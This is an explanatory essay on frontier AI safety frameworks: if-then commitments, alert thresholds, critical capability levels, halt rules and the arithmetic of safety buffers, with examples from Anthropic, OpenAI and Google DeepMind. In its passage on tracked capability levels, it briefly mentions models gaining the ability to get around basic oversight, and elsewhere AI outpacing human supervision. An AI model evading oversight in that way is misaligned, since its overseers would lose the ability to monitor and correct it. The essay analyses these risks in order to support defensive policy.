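# Early-warning thresholds and halt commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks

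## What safety frameworks promise

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable ("frontier") AI models of the day explains how it will look for severe risks in them and what it will do about the risks it finds. The frameworks most often cover the risks that a model could help people with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could automate AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can supervise it. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and most leading developers now have one.

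The core of a framework is a conditional promise, called an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place before step Z. Part of its appeal is that someone who expects X next year and someone who expects it in twenty years can both agree to it, because the burdensome safeguards are required only once a model can do X.

### A model that could help a novice

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one example of X is a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. For Y, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate models that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls that exempt trusted users from the screening, rewards for outsiders who find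 jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and controls against theft of the model. In the simplest version of the promise, Z is release to the public.

The critical level is the level of capability named in X. To judge whether a model has reached it, a company has to choose a baseline for the model's help, and companies have chosen different ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes OpenAI's wording, under which a model reaches the level if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline in the past, small gains from one model to the next add up. If a company instead compared each new model with the previous year's models, each might add only a little help, and no single release would ever reach the critical level.

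The names of the levels also differ and are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it can help a novice create a known biological threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. Microsoft grades models from low to critical. According to METR, a Microsoft model is "high" if it gives meaningful help to a person with a science education in making a known weapon, and "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. So a model that is "High" at one company may have the same abilities as a model that has passed a "critical capability level" at another. Both labels mark critical levels in the sense used here, because reaching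 either one requires new safeguards.

### When a promise applies

The step Z can fall at any of four stages in a model's life.

In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of text and other data. This stage forms its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so they could be stolen before anyone uses the model. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Internal deployment means that the company's own staff and systems use the model. External release can mean giving a few trusted testers access, launching a public product, or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

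For a model at its High level, OpenAI promises safeguards against misuse before deployment and appropriate security controls during development. For a model at its Critical level, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. Requiring safeguards during development can interrupt training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the report.

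Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires protections at different stages depending on the type of risk. A model that people could misuse needs protections against misuse only before external release, so the company may continue to train it and use it internally without them. For a model that could greatly speed up AI research, the company also requires protections before "high-risk internal deployment". The requirements differ because the public cannot misuse a model that only employees can reach, whereas a model that does much of a company's research could cause harm without being released.

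The timing of tests limits these commitments, since a company can act on a dangerous capability only once it has tested for it. Google DeepMind requires its full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external deployment. It says it manages risk throughout development, and it checks later versions for material changes after post-training runs. Still, a promise about internal use offers little protection if the decisive test comes just before release.

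### Two kinds of safeguard

Security mitigations protect the weights against theft or tampering. Deployment mitigations protect against harmful use or harmful behaviour of a model in service. Plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, show what each involves in practice. On the security side, Anthropic planned to require approval from more than one person for access to the weights, to make that access temporary, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. On the deployment side it planned four layers:

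- access controls fitted to the type of user;
- classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time;
- slower monitoring that examines the answers in more depth;
- detection of new jailbreaks after the event, with a procedure for patching them quickly.

Security for model weights and filters on model use cannot replace each other. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without the company's filters, and even the best weight security does not stop a public chatbot from answering a dangerous question.

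How much protection a company needs against jailbreaks and against theft depends on the route to harm. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop. With novices, the worry is that large numbers of people will get an unguarded model, and Anthropic judged that a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any question, was a likelier cause of that than theft. This argument is reasonable for novices but weaker for a well-funded group that wants one copy of a model to develop a new weapon. For that case, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security.

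Publishing a model's weights removes most of the protection that security and filters provide, because anyone can then get the weights without stealing them and run the model without the filters. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may accept a lower level of security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

### From one policy to an industry practice

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy on September 19 of that year. According to a later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company originally promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*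 (2023) on December 18, 2023, describing it as a living document for tracking, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained that the company planned to identify critical levels by tracing the paths through which a model could cause severe harm, then determining the minimum capability a model would need to play a part. Early warning was also central to the framework. The company would test its models often enough to have notice before one reached a critical level, and would apply a mitigation plan once the tests gave that warning.

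Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. Four more have signed since. Signatories agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and pledged not to develop or deploy any model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company writes its own thresholds, so the strictness of the pledge depends on the company's framework.

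By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Having a framework does not necessarily mean that a company has promised to halt anything. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI, for instance, had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

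The table lists the main companies' frameworks as of early December 2026. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are based on METR's December 2025 review.

| Company | Framework | Version or date | Name for the critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Capability threshold |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 | High; Critical |
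| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Critical Capability Level |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 8, 2026 | Critical risk threshold (in the Frontier AI Framework, which it replaced) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | as reviewed December 2025 | High or critical risk level |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | as reviewed December 2025 | Critical Capability Threshold |
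| xAI | Risk Management Framework | as reviewed December 2025 | Quantitative thresholds, without a single name |

Google DeepMind added a lower tier in 2026, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier calls for its own safeguards and is not a warning that a critical level is near. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still assessed models against both tiers. Meta changed its framework's name most recently, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the new framework as a more rigorous version of the old one. OpenAI has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, whose title is easily confused with that of Microsoft's framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote it to explain how its practices fit new laws, and describes the Preparedness Framework as still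 the foundation.

Frameworks also change often. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind issued four between May 2024 and April 2026. Anyone judging whether a company kept a promise has to find the version in force on the day of the decision, because the current text may set a different condition or require a different safeguard.

### Why a warning has to come early

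Safeguards take months or longer to put in place, so a company that waits for a test to show they are needed will find an if-then commitment hard to keep. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, already set requirements for the level of protection meant for the novice case. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that many of the security measures for that level were in place but that its teams were still developing the deployment safeguards.

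Models keep improving in the meantime, and one can reach the critical level first. OpenAI faced this with a model called Astra. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, which calls for safeguards during development. According to OpenAI, a significant number of the model's training and testing workloads were still paused eleven days later, until they could be moved to computing environments that met the new security standard. OpenAI confirmed the designation, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* on September 1.

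An alert threshold is a test result or judgement, set below the critical level, which signals that a model may soon reach that level. It is meant to give the company time to prepare safeguards. Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert and critical levels, called the safety buffer, has to be wide enough for the company to finish the safeguards before a model crosses it. If the safeguards take six months to build and models cross the gap in four, the company will have a dangerous model with unfinished protections for two months, even if the alert is triggered as designed.

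A halt rule covers those two months. It is a promise not to take the next step with the model, whether further training, internal use or release, until the required safeguards are in place.

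## Choosing what to measure and where to set the alert

A company sets an alert threshold in terms of test results, but it wants warning of harm in the world. Connecting the two takes four steps. The company describes how a model could lead to severe harm, works out which capabilities the model would need for that (the critical level), picks tests that track those capabilities, and decides which result should raise the alert. An error at any step carries through to later steps.

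### From a path to harm to a test score

Companies call the first step threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes how it works for cyberattacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company begins with the worst outcomes it can identify, drawing on past attacks and specialists. It then specifies who the attacker is, what skills and resources they have, and which steps they must complete. Finally, it looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers today, because a model's help matters most there.

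Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company roughly estimated how far a model could lower the cost of a serious cyberattack. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years and divided each into seven phases. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what every phase cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Estimates from one or two people per attack are limited evidence, though it is hard to see where better data would come from.

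The second step is to define a critical level based on the path to harm. For cyberattacks, a model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

The Frontier Model Forum compares the ways a company could define its threshold. Training computation is the easiest thing to measure, but more computation does not always mean more risk. The probability and size of the harm would be the most direct measure, but nobody can estimate them reliably. Most companies use capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to it than computation is. As of January 2026, Meta's thresholds instead described outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Outcomes connect directly to real harm, but scenarios that are both realistic and complete are difficult to write.

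In the third step, the company chooses tests. From its study of past attacks, Google DeepMind identified four skills that attackers need: gathering information about a target, building tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. It then commissioned challenges that test those skills. This choice depends on the company's stated assumption that AI would make sophisticated attacks cheaper by fully or partly automating these skills.

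*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how such assumptions fit together. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The template is for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. It starts from risk models, derives proxy tasks from them, specifies the test conditions, and then presents the results. The argument can fail at several points. For example, a model might be unable to complete any of the tasks and still be dangerous if the tasks leave out a route that attackers would use.

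The last step is to choose the score that triggers the alert. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, asks companies to publish two sets of scores. The company is confident that a model scoring below the "early warning thresholds" has not reached the critical level. The "hazardous capability indicators" are the company's best estimate of how a model at the critical level would score. A model that scores between the two might or might not be dangerous.

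This way of thinking about alerts is useful because it treats the cut-off as a level of confidence. A company that sets a low cut-off will sometimes pay for extensive testing and early safeguards it turns out not to need. If the cut-off is high, the company may learn of the danger too late to finish the safeguards. The second error is usually worse, which is a reason to set the cut-off low.

### What kind of result should raise the alert

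The simplest design is to score models on tasks easier than those that would demonstrate the critical capability. Models start to solve the easier tasks while their score on the hard ones is still zero, so the company sees progress early. The easier tests are also cheaper to run. But nobody knows in advance how much harder the hard tasks are. Once a model solves every easy task, it might be another two years before a model solves the hard ones, or it might happen in the next release.

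A partial score on the hard tasks avoids some of that guesswork, because the company is already measuring what it cares about. Partial credit matters most for tasks with several stages. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model has the same, independent chance of passing each one. If that chance is 50%, the model completes the whole attack about 6% of the time. At 80% it succeeds 41% of the time, and at 90%, 66%. A company that counts only complete attacks will therefore see almost nothing for a long time and then a steep rise, while one that counts stages will see progress much earlier. But the stages are not equally important. A model can pass three easy stages and remain stuck at the one that stops real attackers, so experts have to decide how much each stage counts toward the score.

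Some companies use a general proxy instead. Magic, which builds coding models, promises to put a full programme of dangerous-capability tests in place once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. METR's template works similarly but uses more benchmarks. A developer sets ceilings for scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and on tests closer to particular dangers, such as questions about laboratory protocols. If a model exceeds any ceiling, the developer must begin more thorough evaluations.

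METR leaves each developer to set the ceilings, but prints reference scores beside them. On LiveCodeBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 48.8% on problems from the spring of 2024. Magic's cut-off was therefore close to a leading model's score at the time, which makes sense if the aim is to detect when a small developer has caught up.

General benchmarks are cheap to run, and outsiders can rerun them to check a company's figures. METR acknowledges that they are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities. They could miss a specialised model that is mediocre at programming but knows a great deal about pathogens. METR partly addresses this by limiting the lighter regime to developers whose models have no special training on chemical or biological data. An alert based on general benchmarks is of little use to a company already at the frontier, since all its new models would trigger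 it.

Microsoft applies a broader version of the same idea. It tests for what it calls leading indicators, using benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, planning, tool use and software engineering. It then assesses models with frontier-level results more deeply for specific dangers. A wide set of benchmarks is less likely to miss an unusual model than a single coding test. But the benchmarks still measure general ability, so Microsoft can use them to choose which models to examine but not to judge how close any of them is to helping with a weapon.

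Precursory capabilities are more specific. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes them as smaller components that a model must have before it can have a dangerous capability. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies arrange these components in causal order, from basic abilities up to the dangerous one, and treat them as "penultimate redlines". A company would then promise to apply particular safeguards when a model acquires particular components.

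Testing for a prerequisite skill is most informative when the model fails. If the skill is necessary, a model without it cannot do the dangerous thing, however well it performs elsewhere. METR uses this reasoning in its template, telling developers to look for tasks that seem prerequisite to the dangerous capability and that the model cannot do even after serious effort, including further training and better tools. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has the dangerous capability, because it may have several of the necessary skills and lack the rest.

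Pistillo also argues that companies can test for a component more easily than for a broad capability, and that if they all used one standard list, outsiders could compare companies and check whether one had crossed a threshold. The main objection is that nobody understands these capabilities well enough to write the list. Experts might disagree about which skills are necessary, and an international standard usually takes about three years, by which time the list would be out of date. Pistillo answers that companies could begin with the parts they agree on, through a quicker body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and leave the formal standard for later.

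That answers the objection about delay better than the one about necessity. A model may find a way to carry out an attack without a skill that people need for it. Claims that an action is impossible without a certain skill therefore need testing, and it is safest to use the list as one of several sources of warning.

Finally, a company can leave the decision to experts. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI combines automated tests with what it calls deep dives, such as consulting experts and having specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence. OpenAI reported that the group had found that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Experts can weigh conflicting results and notice when a model passed a test for the wrong reason.

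Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold unavoidably involves some judgement. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that a single evaluation is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that the right combination of evidence is still unclear. Many thresholds also depend on whether a model's help is "significant" or "meaningful", terms that companies have not defined. Pistillo cites a stricter ideal from the British government, under which several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met a threshold.

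An alert can come closer to that ideal than a critical level can, because a false alarm does relatively little harm. A company could have a fixed score trigger the alert automatically, which would prevent debate over whether to raise it, and keep expert judgement for the harder question of whether the model is dangerous. Experts could still raise an alert if the score did not trigger one.

### Google DeepMind's definitions

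Google DeepMind now allows more judgement in its alert thresholds. In version 2.0 of its framework (February 2025), the company promised to define a set of early-warning evaluations with "a specific 'alert threshold'". Under version 3.1 (April 2026), alert thresholds can draw on evaluation results, expert assessments and other sources of information. They are still meant to give warning before the next full assessment. According to its glossary, the company sets them "marginally earlier" than the critical levels.

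A threshold can meet one part of this definition without meeting the other. A threshold just below the critical level will give enough warning if models improve slowly, but if one generation brings a large jump, a model could pass both levels between assessments. Google DeepMind provides for this by allowing itself to test more often or change the threshold when progress makes the safety buffer too small.

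The wider range of evidence is clearly justified in AI research, where the critical levels concern how much models speed up or automate the work. Google DeepMind can observe its own researchers, and may use that information alongside tests. It reasons that outsiders could try harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model, but that few would put much more effort into AI research than it does. The drawback in other areas is that the company no longer has to declare that a model has crossed an alert threshold when it reaches a particular score.

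The tracked capability level, which version 3.1 introduced, also sits below the critical level and is easy to mistake for an alert.

| Level | What it means when a model reaches it | What Google DeepMind does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A critical level may be near | Assesses how near the model is and prepares a response plan |
| Tracked capability level | Without safeguards, the model may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm | Applies proportionate safeguards and assesses the remaining risk |
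| Critical capability level | Without safeguards, the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and supports the assessment with a safety case |

An alert threshold concerns what a model may soon be able to do, while a tracked level concerns harm the current model could already contribute to. A company could move an alert threshold because its test schedule had changed, but that would be no reason to move a tracked level, since the harm would be the same. Google DeepMind defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, so a model can reach a tracked level without any formal alert. However, the early-warning evaluations also measure how close a model is to the tracked levels.

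There are two tracked levels so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. The second covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. Cyberattacks have no tracked level, so Google DeepMind assessed cyber capabilities only against a critical level in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon.

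The tracked level for stealth could not act, even informally, as an early warning for the critical levels in the same part of the framework. Those levels measure how far models accelerate or automate AI research, and a model could become good at evading oversight without speeding up or automating that research any further.

The two levels for CBRN weapons both describe help to people with low to medium resources, in the same kinds of scenario. They differ in the severity of the possible harm, which is "significant but not severe" at the lower level and "severe" at the higher one, but it is unclear where either level falls on that scale. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a team member at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the lower level but objects that Google DeepMind does not explain the distinction in practice. The team member also calls the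 definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and asks which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached it.

The objection about harm is serious for anyone who has to run the tests, because a test can measure how much help a model gives but not how many people an attacker would then hurt. If two levels differ only in the amount of harm, the same scores could support either finding, and the choice between them depends on the threat model. A rough figure would help. METR's template suggests that a catastrophic risk might be one that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Google DeepMind gives no comparable figure for either word.

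### Gemini 3 Pro's cyber tests

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, show how an alert works in practice. The company used two sets of cybersecurity challenges built with the same outside partner. The older set has 50 challenges, each testing one bottleneck skill, and 12 of them are hard enough for an experienced professional. The newer set has 13 challenges that simulate complete attacks, with several stages the model must complete in order. The company commissioned the newer set because it expected models to outgrow the older one.

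Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, where Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It solved none of the 13 newer challenges from end to end. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had crossed the alert threshold but not reached the critical level.

The scoring was lenient. Testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 by an unintended shortcut. The company's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and kept them in the total. Without them the score would be 9 of 12, still well above the earlier models' scores.

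Counting a challenge as solved after one success is a cautious choice for an alert, since an attacker can also try many times. But it makes the score depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. A score of 11 out of 12 therefore shows that the model can sometimes do these tasks, but not how reliably. Comparing it with an older model's score is fair only if both models had a similar number of attempts.

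The zero is harder to interpret. Repeated failure, with up to 200 attempts allowed, is better evidence than a single failed run, but thirteen challenges is still a small sample. If they were a random draw from all attacks of this kind, a score of zero would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a model that can solve about a fifth of such attacks. Google DeepMind described the results as preliminary and did not publish how many stages the model completed. A model that fails at the last stage scores zero, just like one that fails at the first, even though it is much closer to the critical level.

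The test also does not match the definition of the critical level, which concerns help to attackers. Attackers can do some of the work themselves, so a person who knows how to connect the stages of an attack could use a model that handles each stage separately. The model's failure to run a whole attack alone therefore does not rule out substantial help. Google DeepMind also based its decision on a review of the results by cybersecurity experts and on outside testing, which found that the model was faster than people on some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. Those findings bear more directly on the critical level than the zero result does.

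Other developers have seen a similar gap between component skills and complete tasks. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported a significant improvement in cyber knowledge and exploitation, while third-party testing put the model's end-to-end ability below that of a human professional. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report found that AI was automating some components of AI research, with people still involved, but that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. This is the pattern one would expect if components improve first, and it is the best argument for basing an alert on them, though it leaves open how long the gap lasts.

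Once a model reaches an alert threshold of this kind, the alert can't warn of further increases in capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber capabilities than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but the excerpt from Google's model card in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same result, that the model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. A company in this position needs a second alert closer to the critical level, and could reasonably base it on partial scores on the newer challenges.

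### How alerts go wrong

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, so it no longer tells researchers much. With 11 of 12 challenges solved, the hard part of Google DeepMind's older set could register only one more success. Other tests at the company had already saturated. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three earlier groups of Google DeepMind's cyber challenges, at undergraduate, graduate and professional level. By the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report, the company had retired its other cyber evaluations because they added little to the key-skills challenges. Companies need to replace saturated tests, but doing so breaks the record of progress unless they run several models on both the old and the new test.

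Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to danger. The Frontier Model Forum warns of contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or published solutions during training. Cyber tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the testers tell it exactly what to look for and even elaborate simulated networks may have no defenders trying to stop it. These errors tend to produce false alarms. It is more dangerous when a model performs below its true ability, and this possibility affects how wide the safety buffer must be.

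In biology, test scores can be a poor guide to harm. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro several multiple-choice tests. Its scores rose significantly on LAB-Bench, which covers biology research tasks, but not on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, so an alert might have triggered on one test but not the other. The company treats the knowledge in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, and calls model evaluations "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where a task depends on practical skill. It therefore also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, which compared novices who used AI models in a physical laboratory with novices who had only the internet. Such a trial directly measures how much AI models help people, but it takes much longer than a benchmark, and the Gemini model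 in this one was older than Gemini 3 Pro.

Companies also often do not publish the cut-off, which is a problem for outsiders. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was "substantially below" its alert threshold for AI research and did not come near the one for harmful manipulation, which it tested in a study with 610 participants. It gave neither threshold. For cyberattacks, it stated that a score of 11 out of 12 put the model above the alert threshold. It also stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold under the previous framework, and it reports a score of 6 out of 12 for the 2.5 models. A reader cannot tell whether the cut-off is 6 or lower, or whether the company raised it in between.

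Fortune reported in 2025 that an AI governance expert had called the safety information in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card "meager". Google rejected the wider charge that it had broken its commitments, and promised a fuller technical report. Companies have a good reason to keep test questions private, because publishing them would contaminate the test, but that reason does not apply to the cut-off. A cut-off such as "eight of twelve" would give an attacker no useful information, and publishing it before the test would show that the company had not chosen it after seeing the score.

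A company can also easily move a cut-off it has not published. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. The later Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, under an updated framework that the company describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. The company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

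The new method may well be better. It aims to assess the harm a model would add, whereas the old one looked mainly at capability in isolation, and expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time. But the alert stopped being triggered in the same months that the method changed, even though the newer model did as well as the older one or better on the published biology tests. Google DeepMind could have shown whether the change of method was the reason by assessing both models under both methods and publishing the four results.

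## How wide the safety buffer must be

The safety buffer has to last until the safeguards are ready, so it must be wider if models improve faster, the company tests less often, or its safeguards take longer to build.

### Deriving the condition

The buffer must be wide enough to cover improvement between tests, improvement while safeguards are being built, and any underestimate of the model's capabilities. In the worst case for timing, a company tests its best model just below the alert threshold, and further training takes the model past it the next day. The model keeps improving until the company detects this at its next test. The company then starts building safeguards, and unless it stops development, its models improve during that time too. The tests may also understate what the model can do, so that it was closer to the critical level than its scores suggested.

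A company needs a scale of capability to quantify the buffer. The early frameworks used effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a model trained with it counts as having twice the effective compute for the same amount of actual computation. Google DeepMind defined effective compute in its 2024 framework using scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's size, data and computation to its performance. It estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

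Growth on this scale multiplies, so the condition is:

buffer factor ≥ (growth between tests) × (growth during preparation) × (margin for error)

A buffer factor of 6 means a model at the alert threshold would need six times its effective compute to reach the critical level. If effective compute grows *g*-fold in a year, it grows by a factor of *g* to the power *m*/12 in *m* months.

The middle term falls to 1 if the company stops improving its models once the alert is triggered, so a company with a narrow buffer depends more on its halt rule.

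### A worked example

The 2023 first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with that buffer tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and that effective compute grows 24-fold a year, fourfold from hardware and sixfold from algorithms.

At that rate, models cross the whole buffer in about 6.8 months, and the company tests about every 5.2 months. If a model passes the alert threshold just after a test, it can grow fourfold before the next test. That leaves a factor of 1.5, which the model can cross in about six and a half weeks.

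If the safeguards take nine months to prepare, effective compute grows almost 11-fold in that time. Multiplied by the fourfold growth between tests, this gives a required buffer of about 43-fold, before any margin for error. Even with continuous testing, the company would need an 11-fold buffer. If it tested at every fourfold rise and cut the preparation to three months, it would still need a nearly ninefold buffer. To manage with a sixfold buffer, it would have to do most of the work of preparing the safeguards before the alert.

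The assumed growth rate is close to recent estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. The paper assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The best models gained 0.55 units a year. With algorithms held fixed, capability rose by about 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. These figures imply that effective compute grew about 26-fold a year (exp(0.55/0.168)). The paper's central estimate for growth from algorithms alone is sixfold a year.

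Progress has also sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the trend changed in April 2024, after which the best models gained 0.689 units a year, equivalent to about 60-fold growth in effective compute.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to cross a sixfold buffer | Time left if a model passes the alert just after a test | Buffer needed for nine months' preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-fold (illustration) | 6.8 months | 6.6 weeks | 43-fold |
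| 26-fold (long-run trend) | 6.6 months | 6.4 weeks | 47-fold |
| 60-fold (trend since April 2024) | 5.2 months | 5.1 weeks | 87-fold |

An 87-fold buffer is about 0.75 units on the same scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o (1.77) and its later reasoning model o3 (2.51). A company that needed nine months would therefore have to raise the alert when its best model was as far below the critical level as GPT-4o was below o3, which is a long way to extrapolate from test results.

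These figures are very uncertain. The conversion from capability to computation is based on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and the results differ between families. Ho and colleagues estimate the yearly gain from algorithms at between 1-fold and 50-fold. Combined with fourfold growth from hardware, that range implies a buffer of 11-fold to more than 200-fold. Since a buffer that is too narrow does more damage than one that is too wide, a company should plan for growth well above the central estimate.

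A company should also expect the rate of progress to change. Before the break in 2024, the trend was 0.352 units a year, equivalent to about eightfold annual growth in effective compute. A company that sized its buffer on that trend would have chosen about 19-fold, but would soon have needed 87-fold. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but their method had an average false-positive rate of 38%. A detected change is therefore enough reason for a company to recalculate its buffer, but does not prove that progress has sped up.

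Capabilities can also jump suddenly, which an average growth rate doesn't show. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought both a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times faster than before. A buffer needs to be at least as wide as the largest jump the company thinks one new training method could bring, even if average growth is slow.

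### From compute intervals to judgement

The early frameworks tied the timing of tests to compute. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it tested for dangerous capabilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after pretraining. It promised early-warning evaluations that a model would pass, triggering the warning, before it came within a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress of a critical level.

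Google DeepMind's buffer was therefore guaranteed to be only as wide as its test interval. In the worst case, a model passes the alert threshold just after one test and reaches the critical level by the next, leaving no time to build safeguards. The framework described the buffer as a way "to account for the gap between rounds of evaluation", which is only the first term of the condition. The current version has the same limitation, because Google DeepMind still defines its alert thresholds by the time until the next full assessment. If a safeguard takes nine months to build, an alert could meet that definition and still come nine months too late.

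Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework no longer uses a multiple of computation to decide when to test. When the company completes a post-training run, it checks whether the new model version differs materially from the last one it fully assessed, looking at the model's origin, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks. A later version gets a new full assessment before external release if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and the company also believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

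Checking after each run makes sense when post-training produces much of the progress, because a rule based on pretraining computation could miss a large gain. The second condition is weaker, since the company has to judge the new risk before deciding whether to assess it. Google DeepMind can use shortened early-warning evaluations to help it decide, but it does not promise to. It also states no maximum growth between assessments, so an outsider cannot calculate how wide the buffer should be.

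The company can also raise the alert threshold after a model crosses it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious. But raising the threshold narrows the buffer, so the company should first check that the remaining buffer leaves enough time to put its safeguards in place.

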